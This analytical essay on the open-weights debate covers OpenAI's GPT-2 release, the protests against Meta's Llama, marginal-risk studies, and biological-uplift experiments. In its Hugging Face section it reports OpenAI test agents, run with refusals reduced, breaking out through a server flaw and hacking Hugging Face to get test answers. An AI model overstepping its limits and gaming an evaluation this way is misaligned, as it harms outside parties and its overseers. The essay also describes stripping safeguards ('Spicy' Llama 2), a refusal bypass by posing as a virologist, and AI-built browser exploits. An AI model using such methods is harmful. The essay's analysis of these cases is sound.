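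KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), by a former OpenAI intern, discusses accusations that the company was trying to generate hype. Frightening headlines about a model too dangerous to release were certainly good publicity.

OpenAI then released GPT-2 in steps, with a version of 355 million parameters in May, one of 774 million in August and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), its August report, says that the delay was meant to let researchers reduce the risks and let the public learn to distrust what it reads. By then OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. It had also partnered with outside researchers to test its worries, with mixed results:

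- A Cornell team found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the New York Times. A person had picked out the better samples.
- Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.
- OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low for the detector to be used alone.

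When OpenAI released the full weights of GPT-2, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen some talk of using the model for spam and phishing, but no working code or actual cases. It added that it could not be aware of every threat.

That result weakens the original warning, but less than it first appears to, because OpenAI might have missed some misuse of the versions people had downloaded, and the most capable version had been unavailable for most of the period. OpenAI also seemed to take evidence into account. Readers in Cornell's study rated the full model's credibility at 6.91 out of 10 and the 774-million-parameter version's at 6.72. In an early use of marginal risk, OpenAI cited this small difference as a reason for releasing the full model.

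### The money arrives

On 11 March 2019, 25 days after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI introduced a for-profit arm. Its first investors could earn up to 100 times their investment, and Altman had told Musk the week before that a multibillion-dollar investment was under discussion. A company about to seek billions has a reason to look both powerful and responsible.

OpenAI was planning its for-profit structure before GPT-2 made headlines, though the timing is suggestive. OpenAI says it realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars for computing. The *OpenAI Email Archives* include a note of 25 March 2018 in which Musk's associate Shivon Zilis described Altman's plan to let large companies invest for a capped return. Eight days later Altman sent Musk a draft of the Charter, which included the sentence about publishing less for safety's sake. So the people who wrote the Charter already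 had investors in mind.

A competitive argument against openness was also circulating by then. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who ran AI at Tesla, warned Musk that OpenAI could not match Google's spending and that its open research might be helping Google "for free". Musk forwarded the email to OpenAI's leaders and said Karpathy was "exactly right".

The release of the full GPT-2 in November counts against a purely commercial explanation, because OpenAI had investors by then and still gave the weights away. The release rules out a plan to keep GPT-2 as a product, but it is consistent with the hype theory, since the publicity had come in February.

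By March 2023 OpenAI had a successful product in ChatGPT and a close partnership with Microsoft, and it disclosed far less than before. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omitted the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, "given both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. OpenAI planned to share more details with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh those two concerns against the scientific value of openness. An early version of its mission page had promised not to "keep information private for private benefit" and had allowed secrecy only for safety reasons. Withholding details for competitive reasons was hard to reconcile with that promise. Critics quoted in a Verge article, excerpted by downes.ca, said the secrecy would also make it harder to develop safeguards.

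Sutskever defended the policy that month. When The Verge asked him why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research, he said "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong", and predicted that within a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing AI was unwise, as timboucher.ca quotes him. This admission is odd because his 2016 email had described openness as a temporary policy. Analytics India Magazine's *Stop Questioning OpenAI’s Open-Source Policy* reports him as saying that staying ahead of rivals had been the company's first priority in keeping the model closed.

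Sutskever went further in *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI*, a talk that Stanford eCorner published in April 2023. The interviewer asked whether OpenAI had closed its models for safety or because it needed Microsoft's cash. Sutskever answered that capabilities were "still not that high" and that the field was in "the competitive phase". He said safety would become the main reason later, and gave the example of an AI that could set up a biological research lab by itself, from the paperwork to hiring the technicians.

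### What an early date can establish

Alexander's essay and Bostrom's paper show that closed labs did not invent the safety case against openness to protect their sales, since both appeared before there was a market and neither man had a model to sell. But companies could still have exploited other people's sincere fears, as LeCun charged.

Sutskever's case is more instructive because he explained himself both before and after there was a market. In 2016 he expected OpenAI to become less open for safety reasons as AI grew more powerful. By 2023 it had done so, but he said safety was not yet the main reason. By his account, competition was enough reason to keep GPT-4 secret, and safety alone would not have been. His belief was sincere and long-standing, but it did not determine when OpenAI acted. "Pretext" is still the wrong word for the GPT-4 report, which openly put competition first. The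 word would fit better if OpenAI later cited only safety for a decision it had made for both reasons.

The early arguments by Alexander, Sutskever and the GPT-2 team were also about what OpenAI should do with its own research, whereas the current dispute is about legal limits on other developers. In the GPT-2 announcement, OpenAI asked governments to monitor the effects of AI but did not ask them to stop anyone else from publishing. A developer that keeps its own model private on principle does not necessarily want a law that binds its competitors. A company's view of its own releases can also change, as OpenAI's did when it returned to open weights in 2025. An email from 2016 therefore cannot settle why a company pushes for a particular rule years later.

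## The 2023 campaign against Meta's releases

In 2023 people with no AI model to sell, including two US senators, street protesters in San Francisco and a group of policy researchers, began pressing Meta to stop publishing its models' weights. If they reached their views independently of the closed labs, those labs did not manufacture the opposition to open weights. Critics doubt that they did, because some safety groups had ties to the labs.

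### From the leak to the senators' letter

Meta announced LLaMA, a language model, in February 2023 and offered the weights only to researchers it had approved. On 3 March, about a week after applications opened, somebody posted a file on the message board 4chan that let anyone download them. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this the first public leak of a major tech firm's proprietary AI model. The cybersecurity researcher Jeffrey Ladish predicted a wave of personalised spam and phishing. "Open sourcing these models was a terrible idea," he wrote in a post quoted in The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023). Meta had not open-sourced LLaMA, but it could not recall the leaked copies. *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate* (Guzman, 2023) reported that the company did not deny the leak and said it would continue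 its open research.

On 6 June Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. The two senators led the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. In their letter (U.S. Senate, 2023), they alleged that Meta seemed to have made no meaningful assessment of the risks, although it must have expected LLaMA's weights to spread. They also complained that LLaMA had few safeguards. They said it would write a note in which the sender pretends to be someone's son and asks for money, whereas ChatGPT would refuse.

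The senators put nine questions to Zuckerberg and gave him until 15 June to answer. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and what it had done to track misuse since the leak. They also asked whether Meta had a policy for deciding whether a model was too capable to publish, and whether it had considered offering access through an API, which lets outsiders send requests to a model while the company keeps the weights. The last two questions were about Facebook users' personal data and had little to do with open weights.

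Blumenthal and Hawley listed fraud, spam, malware, harassment and obscene material as harms, and did not mention extinction. They argued against open weights on the grounds that a company can correct a centralised model after abuse comes to light, "at least at this stage of technology's development". They also praised open-source AI as a way to keep the field from being "dominated by a few select corporations", and acknowledged that criminals had misused ChatGPT too. They did not propose a law or ask Meta to withdraw anything.

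Experts quoted in VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* saw the letter as a danger to open-source AI. Three weeks before the letter, Sam Altman of OpenAI had testified to the same subcommittee and agreed with calls for a new AI regulator. The timing is weak evidence that Altman prompted the letter, though people who suspect regulatory capture will notice it. The senators' footnotes cite news reports, the European police agency Europol and Meta's own documents, but nothing from OpenAI. The senators did present OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4 as an example for Meta to follow, which was useful to OpenAI whether or not it had sought the praise.

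Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat, though Meta reaffirmed its "commitment to an open science-based approach to AI".

### Llama 2 and the protest

Six weeks after the letter, on 18 July, Meta published the weights of Llama 2 for anyone to download. Robison (2023), in *Meta’s new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print*, described licence terms that shut out competitors with more than 700 million monthly users. IEEE Spectrum's *Protesters Decry Meta’s “Irreversible Proliferation” of AI* was therefore wrong to say that Meta had released Llama 2 "without any restrictions". It was right that the company had "doubled down", because Meta had vetted applicants for LLaMA but did not vet anyone for Llama 2.

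Holly Elmore, who had worked at the think tank Rethink Priorities, organised a protest outside Meta's San Francisco office on 29 September. The call to attend, *Protest against Meta’s irreversible proliferation*, posted on the forum LessWrong, demanded that Meta stop releasing weights, take AI risks seriously and accept responsibility for harms caused by its models. One banner read "Don't open source doomsday". The turnout is unclear because DailyAI reported only "a group of protestors". In a later thread, *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*, the organiser put the cost at about $2,000, not counting her salary. A reader objected that the protesters' own time would bring it above $10,000.

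In the press release, which appears in insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023), Elmore said governments should regulate AI as they regulate medicines and aircraft, "so that it is safe before it is released". Supporters added that Llama models could help with phishing, cyberattacks and biological attacks. Elmore was mainly concerned about future models, and DailyAI quoted her as calling the release of weights a dangerous policy that would become more dangerous as models grew more powerful.

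Elmore's own side was divided. In replies on LessWrong, one reader listed among the advantages of open release that it "decreases income for leading AI labs such as OpenAI and Google". Another warned that a protest against Meta would make the developers of more advanced models look better by comparison. A third pointed out that Meta had also released a version of Llama 2 without safety training, so it was misleading to talk of stripping out the model's safeguards. Elmore admitted she had not known this and promised to change her wording.

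The remark about income suggests that the campaign was not run for the closed labs' benefit, since someone protecting their revenue would not count its loss as an advantage. The second reader's warning is a stronger criticism. Elmore's press release contrasted Meta with "other top AI labs" that kept their weights private, which praised those labs even if she did not intend to help them.

She called the protest "kind of an experiment" and found it harder than expected to explain why releasing weights was dangerous. She wrote that her next events would probably call for a pause in AI development instead. Three weeks later, the campaign group PauseAI and its partners announced protests at seven locations in six countries. In 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, whose 2015 essay had alarmed OpenAI's founders, asked who was leading the case against open weights and answered "Nobody's admitted to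 it" in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*.

Other campaigners in 2023 wanted limits on AI development itself. Control AI, which was campaigning in London, called for strict limits on the scale of AI systems and for an international safety body. It publicised a YouGov poll in which 60% of the British public supported a worldwide ban on AI smarter than humans, according to the newsletter *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety*. Such limits would rule out the open release of models above a certain level of capability, because nobody could lawfully build them. They would restrict OpenAI and Anthropic as much as Meta.

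A rule based on Elmore's comparison with medicines would have affected closed and open-weight developers less evenly. Both would have had to show that a model was safe before release. But a closed lab could have pointed to its monitoring and its power to withdraw the model, while an open-weight developer would have had to satisfy the regulator that the model was safe even after strangers had modified it.

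### The policy researchers' argument

The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, and collaborators elsewhere made a more careful case the same autumn. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) argued that some powerful models likely to arrive in the near future would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. The paper used "highly capable" to mean models that often match or beat people across a broad range of mental tasks. The dangers were serious physical harm and disruption to the basic functions of society. None of the 22 authors listed an AI developer among their affiliations.

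Open-source software was the obvious counterexample, because publishing code usually makes it safer. Seger and colleagues argued that flaws in AI models are harder to fix. Developers can usually repair ordinary software quickly and completely, and automatic updates deliver the repair to users. A flaw in an AI model may take much longer to understand, and the repair is often partial. The developer also cannot make people install it, and anyone who wants an ability that a safety update removes will keep the old version.

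Attackers gain a lot from having a model's files. They could remove the safety filter on the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting one line of code. Running a model also costs far less than training one. Seger and colleagues estimated that the largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, and that a 750-word prompt cost at most 6 cents to run. They tentatively concluded from this evidence that publishing AI models favours attackers more than publishing software does.

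They then asked whether developers could get the benefits of openness in some other way. They considered three benefits and were frank about the weaknesses of the substitutes:

| Benefit of open release | Proposed substitutes | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Access for auditors; release in stages; rewards for reporting flaws | Developers may pick friendly auditors |
| Faster progress | Special interfaces for researchers; downloads for vetted users | Labs may favour collaborators who serve their market interests |
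| Shared control over AI | Public deliberation; democratically chosen oversight boards; regulation | Industry may capture the regulator |

Meta had already tried one of these substitutes when it offered LLaMA as a download for vetted users, and the model leaked within days. Seger and colleagues knew this and advised developers to vet recipients carefully and mark each copy to make leaks traceable. Research on a model's internal workings also needs nearly full access, which an ordinary API does not provide, but Seger and colleagues thought such research was not yet advanced enough to benefit much from the largest models.

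The paper accepts that open release has brought large net benefits so far, and states in a footnote that it does not claim existing models are too risky to publish. The protesters outside Meta, by contrast, called the company's current models "fundamentally unsafe". The paper is less consistent about the next generation of models. The same footnote disclaims any prediction, while an earlier passage advises readers to assume that those models could pose extreme risks.

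Seger and colleagues wanted governments to use liability, licensing or fines to enforce safety measures where the stakes were high enough, but did not say which mix was best. They also acknowledged the accusers' main worry, writing that companies "might use safety concerns as an excuse to gain a competitive advantage". They would have had little reason to include that sentence if their purpose was to help closed labs.

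The researchers' evidence was less independent of the labs. For signs that models were beginning to help with biological and chemical weapons, they relied heavily on Anthropic's tests of Claude and on pre-release testing of GPT-4. Outsiders had little choice, since the labs controlled access to the most capable models. A sceptic could therefore accept that the researchers were sincere and still question whether they would have been as alarmed without the labs' reports.

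### Meta's answers

The campaign did not persuade Meta to keep its weights private. In December 2023 its executives said that sharing its technology had brought no major drawbacks, and LeCun saw "no commercial downside", according to Bloomberg's *Meta Says There's Been No Downside To Sharing AI Technology*. These statements did not address the protesters' concern, which was safety.

Meta (2024) came closer to an answer in a March filing to the NTIA for its study of open weights. It acknowledged "a risk/reward tradeoff" in any approach to releasing AI and said that it was "not dogmatic" about open source. In July 2024 Zuckerberg published a manifesto alongside the much larger Llama 3.1, arguing that openness would keep power out of the hands of a few companies and make the world safer. Time called the manifesto a "deft political move", because polls suggested that Americans would welcome laws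 restricting dangerous AI. In *Llama Llama-3-405B?*, Zvi, a blogger worried about extinction, would have accepted the release if Zuckerberg had acknowledged that a limit on open releases might be needed later. He was "dismayed" that Zuckerberg refused to set one.

The 2023 campaign had little apparent influence on Meta's later decisions. Meta launched Muse Spark on its own servers in 2026 without releasing the weights, as Willison noted, but that was more than two years after the protest, and it soon returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer. In an essay at the time, Zuckerberg called for removing hurdles facing American open models, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026).

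### Shared funders and protests against closed labs

Two weeks after the protest, Politico published the best-documented case for treating safety advocates and closed labs as part of one network. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The foundation's main funders were Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Fortune (2023), summarising the report, named OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies with ties to the foundation. The AI researcher Deborah Raji said that only some companies could cope with a licensing regime, and that it would entrench existing monopolies.

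Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that the foundation was separate from Horizon, the organisation running the fellowship, and denied that the foundation had a say in choosing or placing fellows. But *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, a hostile account in The New American, quotes him as saying that Horizon's founders had started the programme as consultants to Open Philanthropy. Even without instructing anyone, a funder can affect which dangers officials hear about by choosing which programmes to pay for. That is a fair concern about policymaking in Washington, but it does not show that a fellow, let alone a protester in San Francisco, was acting for a lab.

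Elmore herself complained about the same network. A participant in the forum discussion *Politico article on Open Phil, Horizon Fellowship and EA* cited her as writing that many institutions in effective altruism, the philanthropic movement behind much AI safety work, would not fund public campaigns for a pause because they feared losing influence. If she was right, ties to insiders did affect which safety work got funded, as the critics suspected, but they also worked against campaigners like her.

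Later protests took place at the closed labs' offices. KQED's *As OpenAI Unveils Big Update, Protesters Call for Pause* reported that about a dozen people gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters in May 2024 to demand a pause. In March 2026 nearly 200 people marched from Anthropic's offices to those of OpenAI and xAI, calling on all the leading labs to jointly stop developing more advanced systems, according to Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026). A pause on those terms would deprive Anthropic and OpenAI of their next products, so it would be a strange demand for allies of those labs to make.

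## The argument that released weights carry a special risk

The protesters outside Meta and the policy researchers who published that autumn used much the same argument against releasing weights, and Dario Amodei used a version of it in July 2026. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some AI models can help people do serious harm, or soon will.
2. Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its safeguards.
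3. The developer cannot see what those people do with the model.
4. The developer cannot take the weights back.
5. So a developer needs stronger evidence of safety to publish a model's weights than to sell access to the same model.

An invented example shows how much of the conclusion depends on being able to withdraw a model. Suppose a developer thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that its new model is dangerous, and expects to find out within two months. A dangerous model does one unit of harm for every month that people can use it, until defences catch up after three years. A closed lab that discovers the danger withdraws the model after two units of harm. An open-weight developer can't withdraw it, so the harm reaches 36 units. To keep expected harm as low as the closed lab's, the open-weight developer would have to reduce the chance of danger from one in ten to one in 180. The numbers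 are arbitrary, but the 18-fold difference comes entirely from the ability to withdraw the model.

### Removing safeguards, and making them last

The premise about safeguards is well supported, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users have neither the skill nor any reason to remove them. The worry is therefore about a few highly motivated people. These people may also study published weights to find flaws in similar closed models, so a release could weaken other companies' safeguards too.

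The best objection, which the NTIA noted, is that customers can fine-tune away the safeguards of some closed models too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers did this to both GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, and concludes that limits on distribution leave the underlying problem untouched. That conclusion goes too far, because OpenAI can inspect the data that customers submit for fine-tuning or stop offering the service, whereas Meta has no such control over copies of Llama 2 on other people's machines.

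Private weights can also leak, as LLaMA's did, and a thief who copied a closed lab's weights would have permanent, unmonitored access to the model. This is a good reason to doubt that keeping weights private makes a model safe. Keeping them private is still less risky than publishing them, which guarantees that anyone can get such access.

Better techniques could make the premise about safeguards false. Most current safeguards teach a model to refuse requests that it has the knowledge to answer. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) explores filtering dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Removing the refusals would then expose less dangerous knowledge. An attacker who has the missing material could still train the model on it. Filtering also probably works better for specialist knowledge than for hacking, which relies on the same programming skill that makes a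 model useful.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes another approach, which adds defensive layers that resist removal while leaving ordinary uses intact. It calls such methods promising but early-stage. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that current off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail against the full range of changes a user can make. It therefore recommends that developers test both the version they plan to publish and the worst version others could make from it.

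According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harmful purposes before release to see how dangerous it could become. This example from a closed lab fits poorly with the accusation, though OpenAI was also the company best able to afford such testing.

### Marginal risk, step by step

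Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for estimating marginal risk:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how large the risk is without open-weight models.
3. Identify the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open weights add to the risk. The comparison may be with existing technology or with a closed release of the same model, but an analyst should not assume that the closed model's safeguards work.
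5. Consider how easily people could defend themselves against the added risk, including with AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The group was mostly academic but included employees of Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face, companies with reasons to favour openness. They checked seven earlier studies against the steps and judged six incomplete, including Seger and colleagues' discussion of cyberattacks. They added that an incomplete study might still be right but could not show, on its own, that open weights had increased the risk.

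The method's results do not always favour openness. Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk from open image models that people use to make sexual pictures of others without their consent. Such models run on a phone, users can fine-tune them on a particular person, and victims had already come forward.

They reached the opposite verdict on software that searches for security flaws automatically, rating the marginal risk as low. In early 2024 they knew of no case in which a malicious user had succeeded in automating the search with an open-weight model. Attackers already had tools for this, such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks, and defenders could use the same tools to find and repair flaws first. The group assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not greatly change the balance between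 attack and defence.

*Open-weight models*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, includes an October 2026 experiment with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Researchers gave the model security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. GLM-5.3 turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases. Each attack cost about $1,000 to develop and required one click from the victim.

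A criminal group could watch for new fixes and attack users before the update reaches them. This risk is not new, because skilled people could already work backwards from a fix to the flaw it repairs. The main existing defence is to update quickly. The experiment is evidence that an open-weight model makes this work cheap, which nobody had shown in 2024. It is weaker evidence of a difference between open and closed models. A closed lab could watch for requests to do this work, but it would struggle to tell attackers from defenders because, as Kapoor and colleagues had pointed out, looking for flaws is often legitimate.

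Browser makers could shorten the delay between publishing a fix and shipping it, which would help against attackers using any model and would not restrict anyone's releases. Much remains uncertain because researchers carried out the attacks, and nobody knows how many criminals would do the same. On this evidence, the marginal risk can no longer safely be called "low", but the easiest remedy may be for software companies to ship fixes faster.

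Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that the steps in their framework do not weigh risks against benefits and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of. They also left out AI takeover scenarios, which were the main concern of Alexander and some of the protesters, so a low score on the framework does not address that concern.

### What withholding one release buys

Keeping weights private helps only until somebody else publishes an equally capable model. Several groups have estimated how long that takes:

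| Estimate | What it measures | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average since January |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI), July 2026 | Cyber capability | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6 to 7 months |

The AISI range comes from two kinds of test. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released that February, on short tasks that each tested a specific skill. On simulated attacks against whole networks, GLM-5.2 did only as well as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI considers the network comparison weaker evidence because it used fewer tests. It had estimated a gap of 6 to 10 months for models released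 between January and September 2025, so it sees the gap narrowing, but the Epoch figures show no such trend.

These lags shrink the 18-fold difference in the example above. If a rival publishes an equal model after four months, any harm from then on would have happened anyway. By then, the open-weight developer has added four units of harm and the closed lab two, so the difference is twofold. With a seven-month lag, it is 3.5-fold. Publishing weights should still have to meet a higher standard than selling access, but a much lower one than irreversibility alone would suggest.

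A developer that is already behind delays attackers even less by withholding its model. In the AISI comparison, GLM-5.2 outperformed DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which was released about two months earlier. If DeepSeek had kept V4-Pro private, attackers would have waited roughly two months for something better.

A two-month delay before an equally capable open-weight model appears can matter if defenders use the time. Suppose they need five months to repair the flaws that a new model can find. If its developer publishes the weights on the first day, users are exposed for all five months. If the developer withholds the weights but gives defenders access to the model from the first day, and an equally capable open-weight model appears four months later, users are exposed for one month. For this reason, AISI describes the lag as preparation time. If defenders cannot prepare against a harm, withholding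 the weights only postpones it.

The measured lag may also understate how long open-weight models will take to match the newest abilities, because researchers can measure it only after an open-weight model has caught up. In April 2026, the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in cyber capability that AISI had seen. AISI's figure of four to seven months does not predict when open-weight models will match them.

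Counting only the effect of a single release also overlooks what developers could achieve together. If five developers are each about to publish similar models, each can truthfully say that its own restraint would achieve almost nothing, even though restraint by all five would achieve a great deal. This favours a common rule over voluntary restraint, but a national rule binds only the developers a government can reach. In *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers was unlikely to stop malicious people elsewhere from obtaining comparable models.

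### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. When the company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it did not know which model had powered the attack, or whether that model was open or closed. Its later report, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), reconstructed about 17,600 actions over five days.

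Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own. It had been testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype could hack, with their refusals reduced and without the filters it uses for customers. The models found an unknown flaw in a server meant only to let them download software packages. Once they reached the Internet, they inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

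People worried about open weights can point out that these models, with their refusals reduced, were roughly like a released model after somebody has stripped its safeguards. The models hacked into a real company without anyone telling them to. OpenAI then deactivated and encrypted the prototype and cut off researchers' access to it, which it could not have done if strangers had held copies.

Defenders of open weights can answer that a closed lab caused the breach, with weights it had never published. They can also cite Hugging Face's investigation of the attack. Its staff first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which "refused a large part of that work", according to a later Hugging Face report quoted by Fortune (2026). The staff had to submit real attack commands for analysis, and the safeguards could not distinguish the staff from attackers. They switched to GLM-5.2, which they ran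 on their own machines, and it helped them finish in hours what would usually take days. No outside company processed the stolen credentials.

Openness helped the defenders in this case, but the incident supports a weaker conclusion than the one drawn by Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face. He said it "proves a point we've long believed," that no single company working in secret will solve AI safety. Hugging Face had been more cautious in its disclosure the week before. It said the blocked requests were "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised defenders to have a model ready that they could run themselves.

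OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders easier access to its cyber capabilities. Such programmes could solve the problem of refusals if victims join before an attack, but they still require victims to send sensitive data to another company. On the other hand, the work needed a competent model, but not the world's most capable one. If Z.ai had withheld GLM-5.2, which was about a month old, Hugging Face could have tried an earlier open-weight model. Estimates of a single release's benefit, like estimates of its risk, should therefore take into account the models that are already available.

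### Outside scrutiny and concentrated control

Safety researchers also benefit from having the weights. Some of their work is impossible without them, including part of the work of AISI, whose transparency team uses open-weight models. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that closed labs offer special access to some researchers who study defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. Outsiders with the weights can find faults that a developer missed or chose not to disclose. But they cannot repair every copy, so their scrutiny improves the safety of later models more than that of the model they examined.

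A different kind of objection is that, even if releasing weights is risky, keeping them private dangerously concentrates control. Kapoor and colleagues observed that the developer of a closed model alone decides what the model may do, and that when many products rely on one model, they may all fail together.

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give foreigners access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Safety advocates want somebody to be able to shut off a model for everyone in an emergency. But a business in Paris or Nairobi that depended on Fable 5 lost it because of a decision in Washington, and no one could have cut off a model running on its own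 servers.

As with Alexander's essay, people can accept the same facts and still weigh the two dangers differently, and neither side needs a commercial motive.

### The argument without a commercial premise

The conclusion does not depend on any premise about prices or market share. OpenAI's prototype is a useful test of this because the company never intended to release it to the public, and the reasons for keeping its weights private would be just as good if OpenAI had no customers.

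The argument justifies a stricter standard for releasing weights. That standard should be highest for a model that would give the public a dangerous ability no open-weight model yet has, and lowest for one that only equals what people can already download. In the first case, it is reasonable to demand testing of the most dangerous version of the model that others could make. A general ban needs further premises, in particular that foreign developers would not fill the gap. Even Hedlin, who warned that released models have no "kill switch", wants the American government to pay for safer open-weight models, because he expects a ban to leave the world with more dangerous Chinese ones.

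If permanent, unmonitored copies of a capable model are dangerous, closed labs also have to protect their weights from theft, check what customers do with their fine-tuning services and contain the models they test. If a lab campaigned against publishing weights while neglecting these duties, that would be better evidence of a pretext than anything in the argument itself.

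## Experiments on biological misuse

The argument against releasing weights starts from the premise that some AI models can help people do serious harm, or soon will. Since 2023, researchers have run experiments to test whether this is true for biological weapons, the most alarming case. They want to measure uplift, the improvement in a person's performance on a harmful task when an AI model helps. This requires comparing people who have the model with similar people who have only the internet, which the two best-known studies of 2023 did not do.

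### A class and a hackathon

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise in a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. People without scientific training formed three groups of three or four and spent an hour asking chatbots how somebody might start a pandemic. The chatbots suggested four viruses, explained in general terms how scientists produce them, and pointed to published methods. Soice and colleagues concluded that chatbots would make pandemic agents accessible to people with little or no laboratory training as soon as scientists credibly identified such agents.

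Soice and colleagues acknowledged the limits of their work, which they called a "qualitative classroom exercise". Nobody in the class did laboratory work, and no group worked without chatbots for comparison. The researchers also granted that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic.

The exercise is weak evidence against open weights in particular. The groups used some open-source models but also GPT-4, Bing and Bard, which were closed, and most answers came without a refusal. Soice and colleagues recommended that outside experts test large new models before release, that developers remove the most dangerous publications from training data, and that DNA suppliers screen every order, but they did not call for a ban on open weights.

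*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) describes a hackathon held that autumn to study open weights. Seventeen people had one to three hours to work out how to obtain the virus behind the 1918 influenza pandemic. Some knew no biology, while others were graduate students in the field. They questioned two versions of Meta's Llama 2. One kept Meta's safety training, and the other, nicknamed "Spicy", had extra training that made it answer anything.

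The organisers told participants to say they were planning an attack. The version with Meta's safety training almost always refused such openly malicious requests, so it could represent a future model with near-perfect safeguards. One participant got past the refusals by posing as a virologist interested in vaccines, but Gopal and colleagues described getting the information from that version as laborious.

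The Spicy version almost never refused requests, and all but one of the participants found it much more helpful. Nobody gathered all the necessary information, though one person came very close. False answers and invented references wasted a lot of the participants' time. Gopal and colleagues estimated that removing the safeguards cost about $200, a tiny fraction of the cost of training the model.

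These results support the premise that people can cheaply remove a model's safeguards. They don't measure uplift, because every participant had both a model and web search. Gopal and colleagues expected the objection that users could find the same information elsewhere, and replied that models make it quicker to find and easier to understand. That is plausible, but their experiment did not test it. They also wrote that openly releasing current models arguably did not yet do more harm than good, but predicted that releasing future models would.

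Open Philanthropy, the foundation whose Washington fellowships Politico investigated that autumn, funded the study. The paper proposed making developers liable for catastrophes that follow from releasing a model's weights or failing to protect them from theft, and requiring them to insure against that liability. Closed labs would therefore also have been liable if their weights leaked.

### Following the footnotes

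In early November 2023 a writer known as 1a3orn published *Propaganda or Science* on the forum LessWrong. 1a3orn had followed the citations about biological risk in the paper by Seger and colleagues, which argued that some future models would be too dangerous to publish. The post set two tests for such evidence:

- Substitution: does the model provide information that people could not easily get elsewhere, for example from textbooks or a search engine?
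- Blockers: is a lack of information what stops people from making biological weapons, or do they mainly lack materials and practical skill?

According to 1a3orn, the cited sources met neither test. Seger and colleagues cited the classroom exercise twice, along with *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), an overview that refers to the same exercise and calls it "an open question" whether models teach dangerous biology better than search engines do. The Center for AI Safety had also cited the exercise as evidence that chatbots can give step-by-step instructions. A legislator counting the footnotes could easily have mistaken this single one-hour exercise for several studies.

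Other support came from closed labs. After experts spent more than 150 hours testing its models, Anthropic concluded that models without safeguards could speed up an attacker who otherwise had only the internet. The company thought the effect was probably small in 2023 but might become a real danger within two to three years. 1a3orn accepted this as some evidence, but objected that Anthropic had published only its conclusions, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the experts had spent a similar amount of time looking for the same information online.

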